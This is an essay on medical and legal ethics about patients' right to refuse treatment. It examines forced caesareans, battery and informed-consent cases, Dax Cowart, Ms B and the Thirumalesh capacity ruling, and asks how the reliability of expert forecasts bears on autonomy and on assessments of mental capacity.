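Jefferson's case looks stronger because her doctor gave the child only a 1% chance of surviving. If we had picked her case before anyone knew the outcome, the child's survival would have been good evidence that the doctor was overconfident. But we know about the case partly because the child lived. If 100 women received an accurate forecast of this kind and all refused surgery, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the children would live, and a law professor arguing against forced caesareans would cite a case in which the child survived.

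Repeated failures are much stronger evidence of error than a single failure. If a doctor makes 100 forecasts that death is 99% likely, one survivor is consistent with accurate forecasting, but ten would show that the forecasts were wrong. Judging the doctor's accuracy therefore requires counting the forecasts that came true as well as those that failed.

### Counting the forecasts

The nearest thing to such a count is a national survey of American obstetrics, *Court-ordered obstetrical interventions* (Kolder, Gallagher and Parsons, 1987). It found 21 cases in which someone had sought a court order to treat a pregnant woman who refused care that doctors thought her fetus needed. Judges granted 86% of the requests, 88% of them within six hours, which leaves little time to find another doctor who might disagree. As Scott (1994) points out in *Resisting the Temptation to Turn Medical Recommendations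 into Judicial Orders*, a judge who grants such an order assumes that the doctor is right about the danger. The judge also treats a disagreement between a woman and her doctor as a conflict between the woman and her fetus.

All the women in the survey either attended a teaching-hospital clinic or received public assistance, and 81% were black, Asian or Hispanic. According to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (2020), Kolder thought the figures might be skewed because most replies came from large teaching hospitals with many poor and minority patients, but she added that most such cases probably did happen there. Parsons thought many more women gave in once a hospital started to seek a court order, and a survey of court orders would miss them.

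In its 2016 ethics opinion, *Refusal of Medically Recommended Treatment During Pregnancy*, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists reports that the medical judgment turned out to be wrong in almost a third of this survey's cases, or about six of 21. If all 21 doctors had been 99% sure, and that confidence was justified, six or more would be wrong in only about one in 20 million such surveys. If they had been only 70% sure, we should expect about six to be wrong. The survey's abstract does not report how sure they were, so the count discredits near-certain forecasts like the one in Jefferson's case but not more modest ones.

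The count may also miss some errors. Once a woman has had the caesarean, nobody can find out how the vaginal birth her doctor warned against would have gone. Andrews met a physician who said he had asked for 50 court orders for caesareans and won 49. If he operated each time he won, almost none of his forecasts were tested. One doctor's forecast was tested in December 1993, when the Illinois courts refused to order a caesarean for a woman whose doctor had sworn that her baby would not survive labour. She gave birth naturally to a healthy boy.

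Fetal heart-rate monitoring, which often prompts doctors to recommend an urgent caesarean, is one source of wrong forecasts. Glasser (1988), in *Strategies to Avoid Unnecessary Cesarean Sections*, put the rate of false alarms at 35 to 50%. A later paper, *Refining the Prediction and Prevention of Emergency Operative Deliveries*, still describes the monitoring as a poor predictor of harm from delivery.

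Yet women who refuse have worse outcomes on average. *Refusal of emergency caesarean delivery in cases of non-reassuring fetal heart rate* (Ribak, Harlev and colleagues, 2011) studied 10,944 women whose doctors advised a caesarean because of a worrying heart-rate pattern. The 203 who at first refused had 3.3 times the odds of losing the baby around birth, after adjustment for differences such as age. *Refusal of treatment in obstetrics* (Ohel, Levy and colleagues, 2009), a broader study by an overlapping team, compared 1,898 women who refused some intervention with 164,064 who did not. Around birth, 3.3% of the refusers' babies died, compared with 1.5% of the others'. Other differences between the groups explained part of that gap.

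The worst results come from Nigeria. Chigbu and Iloabachie (2007), in *The burden of caesarean section refusal in a developing country setting*, followed 62 women who declined a planned caesarean and a matched group who accepted one. Among the refusers, 34% of the babies and 15% of the mothers died, compared with 5% and 2% in the other group. Some refused because they could not afford the operation or were afraid of dying from it.

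Even there, about two-thirds of the babies whose mothers refused the operation lived. A doctor who had told each woman that her baby would die would have been wrong most of the time, but his advice to have the operation would still have been good. A healthy birth after a refusal can therefore show that a forecast of near-certain death was wrong without showing that the advice was bad.

### The case for compulsion

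If the Georgia judge's figures were right, operating on 100 women in Jefferson's position would save about 99 children and 50 of the women. He had to decide within days, for a child who had no say. Hill, one of the state's justices, noted medical testimony that a delay of 30 minutes after bleeding began could be fatal. The judge also sensibly guarded against error by requiring a new scan first. In *Court-ordered cesarean section*, Elkins, Andersen and colleagues (1989) defend such orders in rare situations, where preventing a late fetal death or a lifelong disability outweighs the mother's autonomy.

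The error count does not defeat this argument, so anyone who opposes the orders needs another reason. If a third of the forecasts are wrong, two-thirds may be right, and many people would accept one needless caesarean to save two children.

Compulsion can do harm even when the forecast is right. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists warns that women who fear forced treatment may avoid prenatal care, which could leave more babies worse off. Women forced into surgery may also resent it long afterwards. Legal Action Group's *R v Collins, Pathfinder Mental Health Services NHS Trust and St George's* describes an English patient, S, who remained angry after a forced caesarean and at first rejected her baby, though the two later bonded.

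Jefferson's case also involved her child's life. Hill wrote that courts had generally let competent adults refuse lifesaving treatment when the state's only interest was in saving the patient. Until this case, he had thought that no court could order a competent adult into surgery. He decided otherwise because of the child, and Mill himself allowed force to prevent harm to others. People disagree about whether a fetus counts as another person. Even if it does, the law does not usually make one person undergo an ordeal to save another. *Jefferson v. Griffin Spalding County Hospital Authority* (1983), a law journal note on the case, points out that the common law imposes no general duty to rescue, and that the Georgia court seemed to make an exception for pregnancy. C's case does not raise this question because only his own life was at stake.

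The American Medical Association (1990) opposed court orders in general but thought that one might be appropriate if the treatment carried little or no risk for the woman, barely invaded her body and would clearly prevent grave harm to the fetus. A caesarean hardly meets the second condition, because it cuts through the abdomen and the womb. Meeting the third would require a more reliable forecast than many of those in the 1987 survey.

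### How forecasts enter a judgment of capacity

In later cases, courts gave the decision to the patient. In 1987 a judge in Washington ordered a caesarean on Angela Carder, who was 26 and a half weeks pregnant and within days of dying from cancer. Doctors gave the fetus a 50 to 60% chance if they operated promptly, and the judge admitted that he did not clearly know what Carder wanted. The baby died within hours and Carder two days later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Family Wins Settlement Over Forced Cesarean*, the operation was listed as a contributing factor in her death. Neither the baby's death nor C's survival shows that the doctors' forecast was wrong. In *In re A.C.* (1990), the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals set the order aside and held that the patient decides in "virtually all cases". If she cannot decide, judges must work out what she would have chosen, and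 both rules apply however the operation turns out.

The English Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997) stated the right even more firmly, holding that a competent patient may refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if she will die. But the court ruled against MB, who had brought the appeal. She wanted a caesarean because her baby lay feet first and doctors put the risk to it at 50%, but each time she panicked at the anaesthetic needle or mask. The judges held that panic had temporarily taken away her capacity, so doctors could treat her in her best interests. The next morning she consented, and she had a healthy boy.

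Medical error can still weaken a right that depends on capacity. The judges in MB's case repeated an earlier ruling that the more serious a decision is, the more capacity the patient needs to make it, so a doctor who overstates the risk of death also raises the standard the patient has to meet. This could have happened in C's case. Thorpe discounted the opinion of C's psychiatrist partly because nobody had told her that the danger had receded, and he thought her belief that C was about to die had affected her view of C's capacity. In 1996 another judge went further with a woman in labour who said she would rather die than have a second caesarean. Her obstetrician thought her fully competent, but the judge concluded that anyone who could accept death in that way was not weighing things properly. The Court of Appeal doubted that he had the evidence for this.

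In its 2016 opinion, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists opposes coercion on grounds of both autonomy and the limits of prediction, calling it ethically impermissible and "medically inadvisable because of the realities of prognostic uncertainty". An earlier opinion, quoted in Contemporary OB/GYN's *Refusal of C-Section*, had allowed for court orders in extraordinary circumstances that the committee "cannot currently imagine". The 2016 opinion has no such exception. Better prediction would weaken the medical objection to coercion but not the ethical one.

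### Being right for unrelated reasons

Jefferson and C were both right that they could do without the operation, but neither had medical grounds for thinking so. Jefferson believed that God had healed her, and C had a fixed objection to losing his foot. Overriding their refusals would have done the same harm whatever their reasons. Surgery that Jefferson no longer needed would have been just as unnecessary whether she had objected on religious or medical grounds.

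Jefferson's reasons do affect what a doctor can learn from her refusal. Nothing suggests that people who believe in divine healing are better than others at sensing where the placenta lies, so her refusal gave the doctor no reason to lower his estimate. If all refusals were like hers, the fallibility rationale would give people little protection against an adviser who has long been right almost every time. Her refusal did lead the judge to order another scan, which showed that the placenta had moved. But doctors could recheck the diagnosis whenever a patient refuses and still override her if it holds up.

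Under the autonomy rationale, a patient does not need good reasons to refuse treatment. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a later English case about gangrene, the Court of Protection said that a capable adult's decision "does not have to be justified to anyone". The rationale still fits C better than Jefferson. She relied partly on a belief about her body that could have been false, and much of the harm would have fallen on her child. C said that he would rather die than lose a foot, so death from the gangrene would have been the outcome he claimed to prefer. It is less clear that he thought he was risking death. The psychiatrist whose evidence Thorpe preferred doubted that C really believed he could die soon, although Thorpe himself found that C believed what the doctors told him "in his own way".

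## When the medicine was sound and consent was missing: Anna Mohr, Dax Cowart and Ms B

Jefferson and C turned out not to need the operations they refused, so anyone defending their refusals can point to a mistaken forecast. Anna Mohr's surgeon found a real disease and treated it with skill, and she sued him anyway. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's opinion in her case, *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), she went to Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, about trouble with her right ear. He found a perforated eardrum and a polyp, and advised her to have the polyp removed along with some small bones of the middle ear that were probably diseased. He could not fully examine her left ear because something was blocking it. Mohr agreed to an operation on the right ear.

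Once she was unconscious, Williams examined the left ear thoroughly and found it in worse condition than the right, with dead bone in the wall of the middle ear. The right ear was less diseased than he had expected, so he operated on the left ear instead, removing part of the eardrum and scraping away the diseased bone. The judges called the operation "in every way successful and skilfully performed", though Mohr said it had greatly damaged her hearing.

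### Why success was no defence

Mohr sued for *battery*, which in civil law means touching someone's body without their permission or some other legal justification. Negligence, by contrast, is carelessness that causes harm. Williams's lawyers argued that he could not have committed battery, since the ear was dangerously diseased, he had operated well, and nobody had shown that he meant any harm. The judges thought this argument had some merit but rejected it, because a patient suing for damages does not have to prove unlawful intent, as a prosecutor must to convict someone of assault. They reasoned that a patient who agrees to an operation in effect makes a contract that authorises the surgeon to do what she agreed to "but no further".

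The judges did make an exception for emergencies. A surgeon may treat an unconscious accident victim, and he may extend an operation if he finds an unexpected threat to the patient's life or health. But Williams had discovered the disease in a separate examination, and Mohr had never had any trouble with that ear. She was nervous about anaesthetics, so she might well have preferred that he go ahead rather than put her under twice. That is a fair point in his favour, but it is a guess, and he could have let her wake up and asked her.

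The benefit of the operation did affect how much Williams owed. The first jury awarded Mohr $14,322.50, which the trial judge thought excessive. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his order for a new trial and said the damages should take into account the disease, the good the operation had done and the surgeon's good faith. The second jury awarded $3,500. The trial judge then ruled for Williams on the ground that there had been an emergency, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Mohr v. Williams* (1906) and left Williams free to ask for another trial.

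By then the judges were less sure that Williams had handled the case well. He had known that something was blocking the left ear but did nothing about it for nearly three weeks, which they found "suggestive of inattention and negligence". Most of the doctors who testified that the operation was urgent relied on his description of the ear. Mohr also claimed to have lost hearing, so nobody can tell how much of the $3,500 was for the missing consent.

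Suppose Williams was right about everything and Mohr heard better afterwards. On the court's reasoning, he still committed battery, because he cut into a part of her body that she had not let him touch. But there would be little injury to compensate, and the benefit of the operation would reduce the compensation further.

### From forbidden surgery to undisclosed risks

Mohr had not refused surgery on her left ear, because nobody had asked her about it. Mary Schloendorff said she had refused an operation. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), she entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint, and a doctor found a lump. She agreed to let the doctors examine it under ether but told them there must be no operation. At midnight, as a nurse prepared her, she repeatedly asked whether the nurse understood this.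 The next day surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers.

The surgeons and several nurses disputed her story, but the appeal judges had to assume it was true because the trial judge had ruled against her without letting the jury decide. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote their opinion, cited Mohr's case. He wrote that every adult of sound mind may decide "what shall be done with his own body", so operating without consent is an assault. He called the wrong a trespass rather than mere negligence, which means it would have been a trespass even if she had not lost any fingers.

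Schloendorff still lost the case that produced the most quoted sentence in the law of consent. She had sued the hospital, and Cardozo held that it was not responsible for the acts of the surgeons, who were independent professionals. He added that if a patient struggled or cried out to avoid an operation, a hospital that let it go ahead might share the liability.

Later cases concerned patients who had agreed to a treatment without knowing its dangers. Irma Natanson had a radical mastectomy in 1955, and laboratory tests showed no sign that the cancer had spread. Her surgeon advised radiation as a precaution. The radiologist, John Kline, used radioactive cobalt, which was then new, and by her account did not warn her of any danger. The treatment destroyed skin, muscle and bone in parts of her chest. Experts disagreed about whether the dose was too high, and a jury found that Kline had not been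 negligent.

In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Supreme Court of Kansas ordered a new trial because the jury should also have considered whether Kline had warned Natanson of the risks. The opinion starts from "thorough-going self determination", under which a person of sound mind may forbid even life-saving surgery. If Natanson had not given informed consent, Kline was liable however skilfully he had treated her. The judges later refused to rehear the case. In a second opinion, also called *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), they explained that she was entitled to enough information to decline the radiation and take the chance that the cancer had not spread.

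But the Kansas judges treated the failure to warn as negligence, not battery, because Natanson had agreed to the radiation itself. That weakened her claim, because Kline had to tell her only what a reasonable doctor would have told her, and his silence had not caused her injury if she already understood the danger.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave patients a better standard of disclosure but kept the injury requirement. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old typist with pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended an operation on his spine. Spence knew that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis but did not mention it, because he thought the news might put patients off surgery they needed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Nine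 years later he still needed crutches.

The court held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider important, whatever other doctors usually say. It also held that a patient can recover damages only if the undisclosed risk comes about and injures him. Otherwise the omission, "however unpardonable, is legally without consequence". He must also show that a prudent person in his position would have declined the treatment if properly warned.

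Suppose a surgeon performs this operation on 100 people without telling any of them about the 1% risk, and one of them is paralysed. He has withheld the same information from all 100, but the 99 who were not paralysed have no claim for negligence. The paralysed patient has no claim either if he would have refused for unusual reasons that a prudent person would not share. The judges adopted this last rule because a paralysed man can only guess what he would have decided, and bitterness may influence his guess. Still, the rule fits poorly with their own statement that a patient may decide "for any reason that appeals to him".

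The difference between battery and negligence matters most when the expert is right. If a surgeon correctly judges that an operation is worth the risk, and it goes well, a patient who never agreed to it can still sue for battery. A patient who agreed without being told about the risk has no claim for negligence, although the surgeon also took a decision away from him. He might in principle sue for battery, since the Washington judges said that uninformed consent does not authorise an operation, but Canterbury had missed the one-year deadline for doing so.

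### Dax Cowart

Dax Cowart's doctors saved his life, and he came to enjoy it, but until he died he maintained that they should have let him refuse treatment. In July 1973 Cowart, a 25-year-old former Air Force pilot, was looking at land in Texas with his father when a spark from their car ignited gas from a leaking pipe. Cowart asked the farmer who found him for a gun to kill himself. His father died on the way to hospital. The fire burned 65% of Cowart's body, according to *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018). He lost his sight and most of his fingers.

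For more than a year, hospital staff lowered Dax Cowart into tanks of disinfectant, removed dead tissue and grafted skin, while he repeatedly told them to stop. He compared the treatment to being skinned alive. His mother consented on his behalf. According to Parsi and Winslade's *Why Dax's Case Still Matters* (2019), a doctor at a rehabilitation hospital in Houston accepted his refusal, but his mother and his lawyer then took him against his will to a burn unit in Galveston. The doctors there asked a psychiatrist, Robert White, to assess his competence. White found him "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill". A second psychiatrist agreed, but the treatment continued.

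In *Confronting Death* (1998), the published version of a public discussion with the Yale law professor Robert Burt, Cowart described his attempts to get legal help. The lawyer handling his claim against the pipeline company would not help him refuse treatment. Staff told him that burn patients could not leave the ward and that the telephone at the nurses' station was not for patients. A letter he dictated to a nurse ended up in his doctor's file. White eventually found him a lawyer, who visited once and never got back to him. On Cardozo's reasoning, the staff assaulted Cowart each time they treated him, provided that he was competent, and he fought them hard enough that any hospital would have known he objected. But no court ever heard the case, so any right he had to refuse treatment did not protect him.

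Cowart took about seven years to find life worth living again, and he tried to kill himself twice in that time. His life improved after White helped him with his chronic insomnia. He graduated from law school in 1986, practised as a trial lawyer, married, wrote poetry and took up karate. In 1996 he said he was happier than most people and had been wrong to think that a life with his disabilities would not be worthwhile. Asked whether he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die, knowing how his life had turned out, he answered with "a resounding yes". Winslade writes in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that Cowart held this view for decades. He died of cancer at 71.

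#### Whether pain had impaired his judgment

Shock and pain can leave people unable to make decisions, and Gerrek argues that we should take this possibility more seriously in burn patients. In 1978 the National Institutes of Health stated that shock makes it impossible for these patients to contribute to early decisions. Gerrek also describes Andrea Rubin, who suffered burns to 58% of her body in 2014. While she lay sedated for about two months, her friends begged the doctors to let her die, and her father told them to continue treatment. Rubin later said that her friends were right about what she would have wanted, but that the doctors would have been wrong to let her die. She believes that she was not fit to decide until weeks after the sedation ended. In a study that Gerrek cites, researchers led by Brewster interviewed survivors of severe burns two to nine years after their injuries.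 All the survivors thought informed consent had been unrealistic at first, and none would have wanted doctors to withdraw treatment.

This is good evidence for treating people in the first days or weeks. It is weaker evidence about Cowart, because he was still refusing after many months and two psychiatrists had found him competent. The patients in the study said their capacity to decide had returned over time. There were only six of them, as Parsi and Winslade note, and nobody can interview patients who refused treatment and died. Rubin, who was treated four decades after Cowart, never refused treatment while awake and felt that the staff managed her pain well.

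Pain was also Cowart's main consideration. It may have clouded his judgment, but because he felt it, he knew better than anyone else in the room what the treatment was like. One episode suggests that he could still weigh the decision. He had refused surgery on his hands because earlier operations had hurt so much. A medical student talked with him day after day, and then the head of the burn unit promised him as much pain relief as was safe. Cowart agreed to the operation, and the doctor kept the promise. If pain was distorting his other refusals, the doctors should have tried the same approach before forcing treatment on him.

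#### Whether his later happiness vindicates the doctors

Burt thought that Cowart had misjudged his future. As a young athlete, Cowart had absorbed the common view that disabled people can do very little, and his mother recalled his fear that he would end up selling pencils on a street corner. The doctors had a better idea of what was possible.

Cowart replied that he had mainly wanted to escape the pain, and his later happiness did not make the pain any less. *Rights, Truth and Consent* quotes him as saying that people fail to understand that "pain can be so terrible that death is a better option". He also rejected the idea that a good result justifies whatever produced it. His suicide attempts support this point. If one had succeeded in, say, 1977, his story would have been one of torture followed by years of misery, though the doctors would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

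It is therefore hard to say whether his doctors were right in the sense needed to separate the two rationales. They were right that he could survive and live well. But the test assumes that treatment served the patient by his own standards, burdens included, and Cowart said that it did not. If we believe him, the doctors misjudged what his future was worth to him. That would be a kind of expert error, so the fallibility rationale could still justify his refusal. If we think that decades of happiness outweighed a year of agony, whatever he said, then only his authority over his own life can justify it.

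#### Whether his testimony can settle the matter

There are reasons not to rely too much on what Cowart said later. He spent decades campaigning for patients' rights, which gave him a stake in his own story. His emphasis also changed. In the interview that White filmed in 1974, he called blindness "one big factor" and said that he might feel differently if he could be rehabilitated enough to walk and do other things normally. In 1996 he said that pain had been the overriding reason and quality of life "a distant second". He conceded that with less pain and much better support he might have been persuaded to accept treatment. Rubin, after similar injuries, is glad that nobody acted on the wishes she would have had.

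Whether the doctors were entitled to override Cowart depends on whether he could make the decision at the time. Neither his recovery nor his later feelings about the treatment settle that question. If his right to refuse had depended on what he would think later, nobody could have known in 1973 whether he had it. His testimony does answer people who defend compulsion by predicting that the patient will be grateful. Cowart recovered, was glad to be alive, and believed that the doctors had honestly tried to help him, but he was not grateful to anyone for fighting his request to die.

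Burt agreed that the final decision belonged to the patient, but he wanted doctors to be able to ask for time, argue with the patient and fix what they could. Cowart accepted much of this. He said he would confront a burned patient who wanted to die, and would give up some of his own autonomy for better decisions. They disagreed about how long the patient should have to wait. Cowart would have allowed a day at most for someone in pain like his, but he might have accepted weeks or months if there were no pain or similar urgency. He feared that doctors would always use the longest delay the rules allowed. While the discussion continues, a patient in agony has to endure the treatment he is refusing, unless the doctors can relieve his pain or suspend the treatment.

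### Ms B

Ms B did get her case before a judge. The England and Wales High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) describes her as an able woman of 43 who had risen to a senior post in social work. In February 2001 a malformation of blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and unable to breathe without a ventilator. Surgery restored some head movement and her speech, and she asked the doctors to switch off the ventilator. Nobody disputed that she had less than a 1% chance of breathing unaided and would almost certainly die without it.

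In April 2001 two hospital psychiatrists found that Ms B had the capacity to decide, and then both changed their minds. The staff had begun to prepare for her death, but they stopped. In August an independent psychiatrist found her competent, and the hospital accepted this but kept the ventilator running. Its doctors had looked after her for months and liked her, and one said she felt she was being asked to kill Ms B.

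As a compromise, Ms B's doctors offered to reduce the ventilator's support gradually over about three weeks and not restore it if she struggled. She refused because she expected to develop an infection and die slowly, possibly in pain. The judge, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, agreed with her. Ms B had so little chance of learning to breathe alone that the plan meant she would die over three weeks instead of a few hours, and it seemed meant to make things easier for the staff.

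The experts disagreed about whether Ms B would come to value her life. A spinal surgeon, called Mr G in the judgment, testified that many newly paralysed patients ask to die and are later glad that nobody listened, although none of the patients in his own study had gone home on a ventilator. He thought she could not give an informed refusal until she had tried rehabilitation and life outside the hospital, which might take two years. Cowart's change of mind about disability is the kind of change he meant. Ms B answered that rehabilitation would teach her to live with her paralysis but would not cure it, which was not enough for her. She also feared that once she entered a rehabilitation unit, it would be very hard to get anyone to stop the ventilator.

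Butler-Sloss thought that Mr G's advice was probably excellent for most such patients, but she would not make following it a condition of capacity. People often have to choose a treatment without having experienced it, and on his view a patient could never refuse rehabilitation, because she would have to go through it before she was competent to say no. The judge said that for some people a life like Ms B's may be worse than death, and that this is "a question of values". She warned against "a benevolent paternalism" that ignores the autonomy of severely disabled people. If a competent patient refuses treatment, evidence that accepting it would be in her best interests is irrelevant.

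This reasoning would stand even if Mr G was right about Ms B. The judge came close to saying that he might be when she told Ms B that she would have a lot to offer the community if she reconsidered, but she left that choice to Ms B. If the experts made no error, the hospital still wronged Ms B by continuing to pump air into her lungs when she was competent and had told it to stop.

The ruling did depend on experts in another way, because judges rely heavily on psychiatrists to assess competence. Ms B's lawyers did not challenge the findings that she had lacked capacity between April and August, so the court treated only the ventilation after 8 August as unlawful. A psychiatrist who wrongly finds that a patient lacks capacity can therefore take away that patient's right to refuse, even when everyone agrees about the medicine.

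Butler-Sloss held that the hospital had treated Ms B unlawfully for more than seven months. Ms B had asked for *nominal damages*, a token sum that marks the violation of a right when there is no loss to compensate. The judge said she would make "a small award" and left the amount for later. She also said the staff had cared for Ms B to the highest standards.

English judges take the right seriously even when the damages for violating it are small. Butler-Sloss quoted earlier rulings that even the sanctity of life must give way to it, and she held that doctors who cannot bring themselves to carry out a patient's refusal must find others who will. Another hospital had already offered to take Ms B and do as she asked. The right is strongest when a patient can get to court in time to prevent or stop the treatment, as Ms B and C did. By the time Mohr and Schloendorff woke up, their operations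 were over and a court could offer only money, and the better the operation had gone, the less money there would be. Even for Ms B, the threat of damages had little effect. The hospital's solicitors had explained the law correctly in April 2001, but nobody appears to have reread their letter in August, and she had to bring the case herself.

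## A patient who did not believe correct doctors: Sudiksha Thirumalesh

Ms B agreed with her doctors that she would die once the ventilator stopped. Sudiksha Thirumalesh's doctors correctly told her in 2023 that she was dying, but she did not believe them. A judge ruled that her disbelief left her unable to make decisions about her own treatment, and she died a few weeks later, aged 19. Appeal judges reversed the ruling the following July.

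Sudiksha was born with a rare, incurable mitochondrial disease that was getting worse. According to the Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024), she was studying for her A levels at a mainstream school despite kidney failure, damaged lungs and poor sight and hearing. In August 2022 pneumonia and Covid stopped her breathing, and she went into intensive care in Birmingham. For the rest of her life she depended on a ventilator, a feeding tube and dialysis every other day. She remained fully conscious and could talk through a voice box.

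By March 2023 her doctors wanted to limit the dialysis. Her consultant, William Tunnicliffe, said dialysis distressed her and, because of her low blood pressure, was increasingly likely to stop her heart. In July she twice stopped breathing and needed lifesaving treatment, and the hospital trust asked the Court of Protection, which handles cases about people who may lack capacity, to approve a palliative plan. The hospital would end dialysis and not try to resuscitate her if she had another major respiratory arrest, but it would keep her on the ventilator and feeding tube.

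Sudiksha rejected the plan. She wanted to live long enough to try nucleoside therapy, an experimental treatment, in Canada or the United States, and told a psychiatrist that she wanted to "die trying to live". She thought long Covid was causing her breathing problems and that the therapy had a 50% chance of working. Wheeler (2024) reports in *Testing mental capacity* that patients with a similar disease seemed to benefit if they had the therapy early, but researchers were still "some distance" from being able to treat hers.

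*Wish to die trying to live* (Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore, 2025) reports that Tunnicliffe gave her a 25% chance of surviving until the autumn. Her death that September proves little about the forecast, for the same reason that C's survival proved little about his surgeon's. There is better evidence that her doctors were right. Several of her organs were failing, and a world expert on her disease had told the family months earlier that she was entering the last part of her life.

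C, Dax Cowart and Ms B refused treatment, but Sudiksha refused a plan to limit hers. A right to refuse treatment does not entitle anyone to dialysis, but her case still matters for refusal rights because the law uses the same capacity test whether a patient wants less treatment or more. If disbelieving a doctor shows that a patient like Sudiksha lacks capacity, it also shows that a patient who refuses surgery lacks it.

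### What the law asks of a patient

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity, and an unwise decision is not enough to show otherwise. Anyone who says that a patient lacks capacity has to prove two things. One is that she cannot do at least one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
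- communicate what she has decided.

The other is that an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works, causes this inability.

Two psychiatrists assessed Sudiksha. Dr Bagchi saw her several times and thought she had full capacity. She refused to speak to Dr Mynors-Wallis, so he wrote his first report without meeting her. He concluded from her age and from research into long stays in intensive care that she lacked capacity. In the summer he met her and changed his mind.

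By the hearing in August, both psychiatrists said that she had capacity, and so did the Official Solicitor, who represents people in court when they may be unable to represent themselves. Only the hospital trust disagreed, arguing that she was delusional. The psychiatrists had different reasons for their view. Bagchi thought that she had a different opinion about how soon she would die. Mynors-Wallis thought that she had a fixed, false belief and could not properly weigh palliative care, but he traced the belief to her family, who shared it, and found no impairment of her mind. On his evidence, the trust could prove that she was unable to make the decision, but not that an impairment caused this.

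The judge, Mrs Justice Roberts, disagreed with both of them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity* quotes her reasoning at length. She held that nobody can use or weigh information without believing it. Sudiksha knew that her disease was progressive and might one day kill her, but she did not accept that she might have only days or weeks left. Roberts thought this differed from an unwise decision, because someone who decides unwisely has at least taken the facts into account.

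Roberts cited Sudiksha's year of painful treatment among dying patients and her "complete inability to accept the medical reality" as evidence of the impairment. The Official Solicitor objected that this was circular, because it used the same disbelief to prove both the inability and its cause. Roberts replied that she had also relied on the trauma of that year. This partly answers the objection, but neither psychiatrist had found that the trauma had impaired Sudiksha's mind.

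### What the appeal judges changed

Sudiksha's parents appealed after her death. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* reprints much of Lady Justice King's judgment, in which she found that Roberts had followed an old mistake. In 1997, the judges in MB's case said that disbelief may indicate incapacity. Ten years later, another judge cited them for the stronger claim that understanding something includes believing it, and later courts followed him.

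The trust first argued on appeal that where there is an "objectively verifiable medical consensus" about the consequences of treatment, a patient must believe it to understand it. During the hearing, its barrister softened this to the claim that a patient who disbelieves such a consensus *may* be unable to understand or weigh it. The Official Solicitor and the mental health charity Mind took much the same view, and the judges adopted it. Belief is therefore not a separate requirement, but disbelief can still be evidence that a patient fails the test.

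King also held that Roberts had not given good enough reasons for rejecting the psychiatrists' unanimous conclusion. King wrote that when a conscious 19-year-old with no identifiable mental illness says clearly what she wants, "it will take a great deal to displace the principle of autonomy". The judges did not decide whether Sudiksha would have failed the part of the test about understanding and weighing if Roberts had applied it correctly. They set aside the finding of incapacity, which left the ordinary presumption that she had capacity in place.

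In practice, nobody overrode her. Until she died, the hospital cared for her under a plan that her parents had agreed to in May 2023 and that followed many of her wishes.

### How better forecasts could shrink the right to refuse

The ruling protects patients who disbelieve their doctors, but the protection may weaken as the doctors' evidence improves. Roberts had said that a court must be more careful about finding incapacity when the facts are less certain. She meant this as a safeguard, but it implies that a court can be less careful when the facts are more certain. The appeal judges' reference to a verifiable consensus also suggests this.

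There is some logic to this, because disbelief becomes much stronger evidence of incapacity when doctors are more reliable. Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients cannot understand or weigh what their doctors tell them, and that all five disbelieve it. If doctors are often wrong, perhaps 40 of the other 95 also disbelieve them, so only 11% of the disbelievers lack the ability to decide. If doctors become so reliable that only one of the 95 still doubts them, the figure rises to 83%, although the patients' abilities have not changed.

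So if an adviser were almost never wrong, courts could find that far more of the people who disbelieved it lacked capacity, without rejecting autonomy. Judges could still say that a competent adult may refuse anything for any reason, but fewer of the adults who refused would count as competent. This threatens the autonomy rationale more seriously than it appears to, because the rationale protects only people with capacity, and the expert's accuracy can affect who has it.

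Patients who accept their doctors' forecast and still refuse treatment, as Ms B did, are less likely to have their refusal overridden. The risk would be much greater for Jessie Mae Jefferson, who believed that God had healed her.

Even patients like Ms B might lose some protection if experts could also predict how people would feel later. Under the Act, the relevant information includes the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of a decision, and better forecasting makes more consequences foreseeable. When a surgeon suggested that Ms B might come to value her life, the judge treated her choice as a question of values. If a well-tested system could predict with 99% accuracy that a patient would be glad to be alive in two years, a hospital could present the same kind of disagreement as a failure to believe a fact.

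However strange a patient's disbelief, English law lets her decide unless she has an impairment in how her mind or brain works. But the appeal judges confirmed that a court can find an impairment without a formal diagnosis, and Roberts found one that two psychiatrists had not. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, Ireland has dropped the impairment requirement. Under a law like Ireland's, a patient who could not weigh a well-verified forecast would lack capacity whatever the reason.

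### Whether disbelief can express a patient's values

Wellesley and her co-authors argue that courts should be very reluctant to infer incapacity from a false belief. Values influence what people believe and whom they trust, and respecting autonomy means letting people form beliefs in line with their values. Hope can make a patient overestimate her chances without impairing her ability to reason. They also distinguish between someone who cannot believe what she hears, perhaps because of a persecutory delusion, and someone who could believe it but declines to.

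Wilkinson, Moore and Wellesley also make the case, more informally, in *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors*. They compare a patient to a traveller with a map. If she cannot read the map, someone else may need to navigate. If she can read it but does not trust it, she may go the wrong way. They accept that Sudiksha's doctors were right about her prognosis, so their defence of her does not rest on expert error.

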